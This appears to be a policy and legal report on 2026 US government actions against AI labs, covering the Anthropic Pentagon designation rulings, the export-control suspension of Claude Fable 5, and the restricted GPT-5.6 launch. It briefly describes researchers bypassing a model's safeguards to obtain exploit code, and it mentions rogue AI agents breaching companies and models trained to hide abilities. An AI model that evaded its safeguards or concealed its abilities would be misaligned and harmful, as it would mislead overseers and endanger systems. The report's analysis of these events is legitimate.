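The balancing test from *Umbehr* gives the government more latitude because it is acting as a customer. Lin held that the test did not apply. A customer ends a contract or declines to sign a new one, but the President had permanently barred Anthropic from every agency, and Hegseth had told other companies not to deal with it even on unrelated work. She also thought the two men wanted to make an example of Anthropic, presumably to deter other labs and contractors. A government that tries to control what third parties do is using its sovereign power, as it does when it regulates. She added that Anthropic would have won under the balancing test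 too, because the measures went far beyond any risk the government had identified.

At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

On due process, Lin found that Anthropic had learned the factual basis for its designation only by suing. Michael's memorandum stated that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, a basic error that the company could easily have corrected if given a chance to respond. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting without hearing from the company first. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude, so it could have heard Anthropic's side before installing another.

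Lin then considered who counts as an "adversary" under Section 3252, which she read as covering covert acts. She held that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary, even if its stubbornness makes officials distrust it. If distrust were enough, a secretary could designate any supplier he found difficult, and the requirement that exclusion be "necessary" would mean nothing.

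Lin also found procedural failures. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but the Pentagon's record did not discuss any. His six identical letters to congressional committees omitted the discussion the statute requires. Michael had also changed his explanation. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. She concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

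Anthropic lost entirely on its claim that the President had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin ruled that the company had cited the procurement statutes only in passing, and that a claim that a president exceeded a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim. A future president could therefore try to give a similar order for a lawful reason. On a separate claim about agency sanctions, she ruled for five agencies, including NASA and the health department, because the record did not show that their steps were final decisions.

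Lin's final judgment vacated (cancelled) the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). She also granted an injunction against carrying out the bans. But she wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and left it free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Judges Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson heard the challenge to the Section 4713 designation. President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

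In March, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Department of War's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk until the court had decided the case. The judges declined on 8 April, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces in part. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, they called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some degree of irreparable harm", but thought it worse to make the military keep dealing with an "unwanted vendor" during an active conflict. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

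At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas said that even without the worry that Anthropic could switch Claude off, the model "is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

Sharon Swingle, for the government, suggested that the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". She said the Pentagon had used a designation rather than a milder measure because it had to act quickly. Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, replied that if a department distrusts a product, it can simply stop buying it.

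Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Rao, which held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a risk in the continued use of Claude "by the Department or its contractors", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. The mention of contractors is relevant to Dunbar's point because if the Pentagon only stopped its own purchases of Claude, a contractor could still build Claude into a system that it sells to the Pentagon.

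The majority's broad reading of "manipulate" made the Pentagon's case much easier, because officials did not have to prove that Anthropic meant harm. Anthropic had openly said it considered two lawful uses wrong or unsafe, and it trains the model the military would depend on. An official could reasonably worry that a later version would refuse something important, even if everyone at Anthropic acted in good faith.

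The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech. If that is right, the claim fails because the speech did not motivate the government. The government may respond to a supplier's refusal even if the supplier has also explained its reasons in public.

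According to Morse, the majority held that Hegseth could lawfully exclude the company immediately, without notice, on urgent national-security grounds. It also considered weighing a new technology's risks to be the Secretary's responsibility. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes the majority's conclusion that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution. The ruling leaves the decision to an official who answers to an elected president, while judges check that the record supports it.

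Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice. In her dissent, she gave a warning about contractors that enforce their own restrictions, which would apply well beyond AI.

Suppose a company sells the Air Force an engine whose software stops it from running above a certain temperature, and officers think the limit is too cautious. If Henderson is right about the majority's reading, the Pentagon could call that company a supply-chain risk. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the statute's definition of a risk. This should almost certainly read "did not", because the summary's wording contradicts her warning and supports the majority.

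### Where the rulings conflict

The courts reviewed different acts under different statutes, which explains some of their disagreement.

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes, it must be an "adversary" | No, "any person" can "manipulate" a product | Yes, because the statutes use different words |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term | Hardly, because the same officials made both designations on the same day |
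| Could it act before hearing from Anthropic? | No, there was no emergency | Yes, on urgent grounds | Only in part, because Section 4713 has an exception for urgent cases but the facts were the same |
| Did the evidence show a real risk? | No | Yes | Only in part, because the definitions of risk differ |

The D.C. Circuit and Lin conflict most directly over motive. The order of events supports the D.C. Circuit, because Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and carried out the threat after Anthropic refused. By 24 February, however, Amodei had already published his January essay and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. The wording of the posts and Michael's memorandum supports Lin.

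Both motives probably played a part. If so, the legal answer depends on what the Pentagon would have done to a company that refused quietly, and nobody has produced a document that settles this. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way, and found that it had not proved this.

The government no longer claims that Anthropic can alter an installed model. The remaining technical concern is that Anthropic influences what Claude will refuse when it trains the model before delivery. Testers can discover a refusal if they think of the right prompt, but they cannot try every situation that a war might produce.

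Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version on the tasks it plans to use it for, and had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. The D.C. Circuit majority let the Secretary decide whether the remaining uncertainty was acceptable.

But every lab shapes its models through training. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only officials' distrust of Anthropic set it apart. The two courts disagree about how much evidence officials need before they can exclude a supplier they distrust. This disagreement affects the government's leverage more than the definition of "adversary" does, because officials can come to distrust a lab simply for saying no.

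### The rehearing petition and the Ninth Circuit

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objects that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with precedent and with Lin's ruling.

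Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who urged the full court to take the case. In the earlier proceedings, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government, while more than a dozen supported Anthropic.

A majority of the D.C. Circuit's active judges would have to agree to a rehearing before the full court, and they rarely do. Morse expects them to agree this time because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, especially without a count of the petitions the court turned down.

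The court had not announced a decision on the petition by 20 November. Granting it would normally cancel the panel's judgment. But because the Pentagon imposed the exclusion, it would continue unless the court also suspended it.

Since it won, the Pentagon has kept the exclusion in force and said little. It told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation.

The other appeal may no longer matter. On 2 April the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. The Ninth Circuit then put the appeal on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In the meantime Lin issued her final judgment, which replaced the preliminary injunction. The government would need a new appeal to overturn that judgment, and it is unclear whether it has filed one. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin while the D.C. Circuit's decision stood, the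 Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take the case.

### What a refusing lab can now expect

A lab that refuses the Pentagon's terms will probably lose its contract. It may also face an exclusion under Section 4713, and its chances of overturning one in court are poor while the D.C. Circuit's decision stands. It cannot file in a more favorable court, because challenges under that statute go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

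The exclusion would probably begin before any judge had considered it. Anthropic had been under the Section 4713 designation for 205 days when the court ruled. In March, it had put its Pentagon revenue at $150 million a year. If all of that revenue stopped during the 205 days, Anthropic lost about $84 million, which it could not have expected to recover even if it had won. That loss is less than half a day's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but a lab that depended on military customers might not survive until a ruling.

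A lab has better protection against a ban on all business with military contractors. Lin's first injunction took effect 34 days after Hegseth announced such a ban. A court might act as quickly next time, since the government has conceded that no statute supports one, but frightened customers can leave before then. Section 3252 also looks like a weak tool against an American lab unless officials have evidence of covert sabotage. However, Lin is a district judge, so other judges do not have to follow her rulings.

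Lin's retaliation ruling protects a lab's speech but not its refusal, so a lab that turned down the contract term without explanation would have little basis for a First Amendment claim. A lab that publicly explained its refusal would have a stronger claim, but officials might cite the publicity as a sign of hostility, as Michael did.

Officials can also learn from the rulings. Lin found retaliation partly because the President and Hegseth had insulted Anthropic in public before anyone had written a risk assessment. A more careful secretary could record a technical concern first, give the lab 30 days to respond, use Section 4713 and say nothing online. Retaliation would then be very hard to prove. This process would be slower and frighten fewer of the lab's customers, but it would still shut the lab out of the Pentagon's supply chain for refusing.

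## Government influence over the release of new models

No federal law requires an American lab to get permission before it releases a model. In June 2026, federal officials nevertheless interrupted a launch by Anthropic and slowed one by OpenAI. Anthropic received a formal order under export law. About two weeks later, OpenAI received only a request and complied.

A government request can control a launch because the lab has to guess what officials will do if it refuses. They may have a legal power they have not mentioned, or they may try one that a court would later reject. In the yield rule, K is the few weeks' delay the lab accepts by complying, and C is its possible loss if it refuses, the forced withdrawal of a model that customers already use. When K is that small, even a modest chance of a forced withdrawal can be enough to make the lab comply.

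### The executive order of 2 June

The government first tested unreleased models under agreements with the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 with the Commerce Department office now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) reports that the department announced more testing agreements with frontier labs in early 2026. Rozenshtein, a law professor, has since joined Anthropic, according to his Lawfare biography. The agreements gave CAISI access to models but no veto over their release.

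On 21 May, President Trump was due to sign an order extending this arrangement, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning, reportedly to pass on industry concern that voluntary review would turn into licensing.

Trump signed a revised version twelve days later. It cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

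The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for reviewing what it calls covered frontier models. A model is covered if its hacking ability passes a threshold on a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass that threshold, after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

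Under the order, a participating lab can ask whether a model in development is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These partners might be banks and hospitals, which could then fix their software before criminals get the same tool. The order also invites the lab and the government to choose the partners together. It does not limit how long the lab then waits before releasing the model to the public.

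The order does not let officials approve or block a release. Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the order also leaves intact every power agencies already have under other laws, and it creates no right that a company can enforce in court. A lab therefore cannot rely on Section 3(c) to stop an agency that finds a licensing power in an older statute, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

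### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

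On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign national access to either model, even a foreign employee working in the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

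The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method made Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out conflicting accounts from Sacks and Anthropic of how serious the bypass was and what happened next. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the result of the bypass as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's statement does not mention such a request. The company said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the bypass exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find.

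Anthropic later published tests to support its position. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could reproduce the demonstration of the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. These are Anthropic's own results, but it named the models, so false results would be easy to contradict. If the results are correct, the letter denied foreigners an ability they could get elsewhere.

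Officials restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a letter, described by Fortune (2026), that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Tech Policy Press reported that an annex named the approved organisations and that their foreign employees could also use the model. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day after 19 days offline.

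By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, though it said it was already doing part of this. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick tied the change to Anthropic's agreement to look for and deal with security risks, according to the German broadcaster DW.

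Anthropic had a strong reason to want the controls lifted. Its revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter, so losing just over 8 percent of that during the 19-day outage would have cost it more than the $200 million ceiling of the Pentagon contract. The actual loss is unknown because customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

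Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce can send such a letter without first publishing a rule, and has done so fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security.

He cited two legal powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when goods might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

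It is unclear whether either power covers a person who types a question into a model. When a Canadian engineer in Toronto asks Fable to find a bug, the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and the engineer receives only text. Commerce said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that companies have relied widely on those opinions. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

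The letter also applied far beyond the countries in the regulation it cited. The engineer in Toronto lost access even though Canada is not one of those countries. The law firm Mayer Brown found a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services but no precedent for requiring a licence worldwide on that ground.

The Commerce Department could have made a better argument. Export law covers information "necessary" for making or using controlled items, which might include a model's answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon. This argument would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all access to the model only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

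The other argument concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough access lets someone copy the technology, giving access might amount to handing it over. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this, because the regulations treat compiled software more leniently than source code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the compiled version.

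Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so a court probably had little left to decide. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a new evaluation of the risks, so the department has not conceded that it lacked the power. It could send another letter on the same legal theory, and the lab that received it would have to decide whether to comply while it sued.

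### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI held back its next model after the letter to Anthropic, as an analyst had suggested it might, but officials had asked it to. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

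The officials did not publicly cite a statute. Axios' source said they had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. The framework that was supposed to handle such cases was not due for another five weeks.

On 26 June OpenAI gave around 20 companies preview access to GPT-5.6 (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). It gave the government the companies' names. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information cited in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview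 began.

OpenAI's explanation suggests that officials had not persuaded it. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It accepted the limit as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which would make sense if it expected a refusal to cause a longer delay.

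The yield rule gives a rough idea of how likely a penalty had to seem for OpenAI to comply. Altman hoped for a wide release in a couple of weeks, so complying would delay it by about 14 days. An order like Anthropic's might make the model unavailable for 19 days. If a lost day did the same harm in both cases, OpenAI should have complied only if it put the chance of an order above 74 percent (14 ÷ 19). But losing a model after launch breaks products that customers have already built on it. If each day lost to an order did twice as much harm as a day of delay, the threshold would fall to 37 percent. Any favour that OpenAI expected in return for complying would lower it further.

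Safety concerns, rather than government pressure, may explain at least part of the delay. OpenAI also wrote that its tests could not capture every way people might misuse GPT-5.6, so it had chosen stronger safeguards and a "phased release". It had been showing the model to officials since before Anthropic's withdrawal. OpenAI might have started with a smaller group of users anyway, though perhaps without giving their names to the government.

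### Whether the White House approves releases

Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted." The official, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), said that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies" and that all testing and meetings are voluntary.

OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June without breaking any known rule. But Lutnick had spoken to Altman two days earlier and, according to a person familiar with the discussion, wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model. Altman also described the process to his staff as approval. A government decision can delay a launch without legal force if everyone involved treats it as an approval.

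The denial does not fit Anthropic's case at all. From 12 to 30 June the company needed the government's permission, in the form of a licence, to let a foreigner use Fable. Lutnick himself wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### Gold Eagle and the choice of partners

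The June order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It collects reports of flaws from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs, but it does not order companies to fix anything (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). The administration did not specify which agency would run it day to day. In August the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, added a reporting tool that detects duplicates (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026).

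Such a body would be useful when, for example, three labs' models find the same flaw in a hospital's software, because it could arrange a single report and repair instead of three. This work doesn't require officials to decide who may use a model.

On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that officials were using Gold Eagle to decide who gets access to new models (summarised in Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the organisations in Project Glasswing, and OpenAI those in a similar programme called Daybreak. Both lists now reportedly needed government approval, though the White House called participation voluntary.

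If the report is accurate, the legal basis is weak. The part of the order that creates the clearinghouse mentions scanning for flaws and distributing patches, but not access to models. Another part invites labs to "collaborate" with the government on choosing partners, under a framework that agencies had not yet finished in July. Neither part lets officials remove a company from a list. In theory, a lab could add the company anyway, but no lab is publicly known to have tried.

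Control over these lists also gives officials leverage over companies that are not AI labs. If a bank gets a powerful model months before its rivals, it can fix its systems first. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who support early government access, warned in May that a role in selecting partners would let officials "pick winners and losers".

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was complete but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it.

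Officials completed the framework for testing models' hacking ability weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Its legal basis is Section 3 of the June order, so participation is formally voluntary. The public cannot check whether a lab that declines can expect a letter from Commerce, which is the most important thing to know about the framework.

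By early September, a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. Those developers may need to see the rules most, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

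Labs kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic launched new ones around 1 September and changed safeguards that had annoyed developers. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework delayed or altered these launches because they do not know its terms.

### Which launches the government changed

Labs also restrict models for their own reasons, so a limited launch is not by itself evidence of government pressure. Anthropic kept its earlier Mythos Preview from the public because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough. It also planned from the start to give Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Officials did, however, cause the two-week suspension and decide which organisations got the model back first.

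The government may have had no part in the timing of OpenAI's next flagship model, Astra. It was rumoured to launch earlier in the summer, but OpenAI paused some work on its models after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

| Model | The lab's own plan | What the government changed | Delay or interruption |
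|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Selected organisations only | Nothing known at launch | None known |
| Mythos 5 | Selected organisations only | Suspended access, then approved a list of US organisations | 14 days for the first users, longer for others |
| Fable 5 | General use from 9 June | Caused a worldwide withdrawal and a stricter classifier | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Wide release, possibly in phases | Limited the first users to about 20 companies | Up to 13 days |
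| Astra | Undisclosed; rumoured for earlier in the summer | Nothing known | OpenAI paused some model work itself |

Fable 5 is the clearest case of government influence, because it was already on sale and Anthropic objected to withdrawing it. Officials probably changed the GPT-5.6 launch too, but it is unclear by how much. In both cases they won a short delay and some say over the first users, but neither lab cancelled a model.

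### Models that stay inside the lab

A lab can use a new model for months without selling it, for example to write code or train its successor. The June order hardly covers such internal use. A lab may ask the NSA about a model under development, but the 30 days of government access are tied to a planned release, so they never begin if the lab doesn't plan one.

Delaying a launch also does little to slow a lab's research, because its staff can keep using the model. Bailey (2026) notes in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that Mythos-class models already help to write the next generation, and that Anthropic credits Claude with more than 80 percent of its code. A rule that applies only at release can therefore come too late to prevent harm from the lab's own use of the model or from theft of its weights. It could also encourage secrecy, because a lab that expects a difficult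 review can profit from a model by using it privately.

Export law can also restrict how a lab uses its own models. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable and Mythos, so for two weeks it governed internal use as well as sales. But nationality is a poor test of whether internal use is safe. Under the letter, an American engineer could have run a dangerous experiment with Mythos, while a foreign colleague could not help repair its safeguards. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again.

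### The case for review and the problem of secret rules

Officials have good reason to want access to new models before release. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If everyone gets such a model on the same day, defenders are at a disadvantage, because a hospital has to fix every flaw and an attacker needs only one. Even two weeks' notice could let the makers of widely used software repair the worst problems. The NSA may also know about threats that it cannot explain to a lab, and a lab racing its competitors has a motive to judge its own safeguards leniently.

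The events of June support early testing more than sudden bans. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before its launch, but a later report by another company still led to a recall within three days. The recall also took Mythos away from the organisations using it for defence. If Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit, foreign attackers had a substitute that Washington could not disable.

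Longer reviews also require more testing capacity. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a three-month period in which companies released six models. If each model spent 30 days in review, the government would have to examine two at a time on average. With the 90 days in the May draft, it would have had to examine six. However, testers may miss more in a shorter review.

The June order requires the NSA's benchmark to be classified. There is good reason for this, since a lab that knew the questions could train a model to hide its ability, and the questions might reveal flaws in real systems. These risks do not explain why the public cannot read who decides, how long a review takes or how a lab can object, and the order does not require the framework to be classified.

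Without those rules, nobody can tell whether officials treat labs alike. Rozenshtein reported in June that the government had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Hegseth used the order to celebrate having expelled Anthropic from the Pentagon. This looks like hostility to one company, but within two weeks officials also restrained OpenAI, which was on much better terms with them. They may have used a gentler method with OpenAI because they favoured it, or only because it had not yet launched its model and was willing to wait.

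An informal request is also harder to challenge than an order. Bloomberg obtained and published the letter to Anthropic within four days, lawyers criticized its reasoning, and a customer sued, though the Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from most of the court review that agency decisions normally receive. The request to OpenAI left no public document for a court to examine, and OpenAI had little reason to sue over a delay it had accepted.

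Anthropic does not object to government power over releases as such. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, wants a severity scale with a response announced in advance for each level. For example, a bypass that exposed only what older models could already find might require a repair within days, while one that enabled a wide range of attacks could justify a recall. Officials would lose some freedom to improvise, and a lab could work out before launch what would happen if it refused.

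## Regulatory goodwill as an unwritten bargain

Federal officials can help or hurt a lab without changing its contracts or its models. They can approve a permit this month or next year, and they can drop an antitrust case or pursue it. Regulatory goodwill is the use of this discretion in a lab's favour.

In a memo that leaked in March 2026, Amodei explained why he thought the administration disliked Anthropic. Tangermann's *Dario Amodei Says Trump Is Mad* quotes him as writing that "we haven't donated to Trump" and that Anthropic hadn't given Trump "dictator-style praise", whereas he said Altman had. Amodei later apologised for the tone. His complaint implies an unwritten bargain in which labs get kinder treatment if they fund and flatter the president and hold back criticism.

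### What officials can give or withhold

The labs want different things, and officials can grant only some of these things to labs individually. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, belongs in the comparison because it also develops advanced models.

| Favour | Who decides | Labs with the most at stake | Can officials favour one lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | Congress and the courts, though the administration can sue states and withhold money | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Hardly |
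| Data-centre permits, power and federal land | Federal agencies, but often states and local authorities | OpenAI, Meta, xAI | Yes |
| Licences to install advanced chips abroad | Commerce Department | OpenAI, xAI | Yes |
| Restraint in antitrust cases | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Google, Meta, and Anthropic through its deals with larger companies | Yes |
| Support on copyright | The courts, though the administration can take a side | Every lab that trains on copyrighted work | Hardly |

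On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), an order against state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. It also restricts federal money, such as broadband grants, for states that do not comply, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A proposal to suspend state AI laws had recently failed in Congress, as Arroyo (2025) noted in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*.

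An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Illinois legislators later passed, almost unanimously, a bill that makes AI developers hire an independent auditor, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House needs Congress to override, or preempt, such laws. Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). By June 2026 the White House was offering to support bills on child safety and deepfakes in exchange for preemption, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026). This was also a bargain, but an ordinary one between the president and legislators.

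OpenAI asked for preemption in March 2025, proposing that labs which voluntarily worked with federal testers be protected from state rules on frontier models. Anthropic instead endorsed SB 53, a California law that penalises large developers for breaking their published safety commitments. But preemption would free both labs from SB 53, so officials can use it to please the industry but not to reward one lab or punish another.

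Permits are better suited to that. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Trump told technology executives that "we're making it very easy for you" on electricity and "getting your permits", as Wingrove and Dezenski reported. That December, the Environmental Protection Agency set up a group to advise companies on data-centre permits, according to Dentons' *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The Energy Department has also offered some of its land for data centres. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so its suppliers apply for many of the permits it relies on.

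However, Washington often does not have the final say. The county health department issued xAI's air permit for gas turbines at its Memphis data centre. In August 2026 Meta announced a $1 billion fund for communities that host data centres, and OpenAI wrote an open letter to the governor of Texas, according to Semafor's *US tech leaders stage data center charm offensive* (2026). Neither company would need to seek local support if the president could settle the matter.

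Control over chips gives federal officials more power. OpenAI has a large data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates and xAI has one in Saudi Arabia, and the advanced chips for both need American export licences. Trump also said at the 2025 dinner that he could waive tariffs on imported chips for companies building in the United States, and that Apple's Tim Cook "would be in pretty good shape", according to techyes' *Tech ceos ai trump white house dinner*.

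The administration can do little about copyright beyond arguing its position. Its March 2026 proposals to Congress would not require labs to buy licences for training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Judges will still decide whether existing law requires those licences.

### How a bargain can hold without words

Labs and officials can keep a bargain without a contract or even a promise because they deal with each other repeatedly, and each can respond next month to what the other did this month. Suppose a lab wants a chip licence and its chief executive is about to give a speech attacking the president's AI policy. The executive remembers what happened to the last critic and cuts two paragraphs of criticism. Friedrich's law of anticipated reactions would predict this, since it holds that people adjust their behaviour to the reactions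 they expect from those with power.

A simple model shows when this works. Suppose goodwill is worth f to a lab each year, and silence costs it k each year in lost influence and unhappy staff. A lab that speaks out saves k from now on, but it loses f from next year, when officials have had time to react. Let δ be the weight the lab gives to each year relative to the one before, which is lower if the relationship may not last. Silence pays if:

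δ × f > k

As a hypothetical example, goodwill is worth $100 million a year to a lab, and staying quiet costs it $60 million. If δ is 0.8, the lab stays quiet, because $80 million is more than $60 million. If δ falls to 0.5, the goodwill counts for only $50 million, and the lab speaks out. Labs should therefore be more willing to speak out as a president's term runs out, unless they expect the successor to hold the same grudges. A lab can also benefit from building ties with possible successors. In October 2026, Anthropic began an effort to advise presidential candidates of both parties before the 2028 election (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*).

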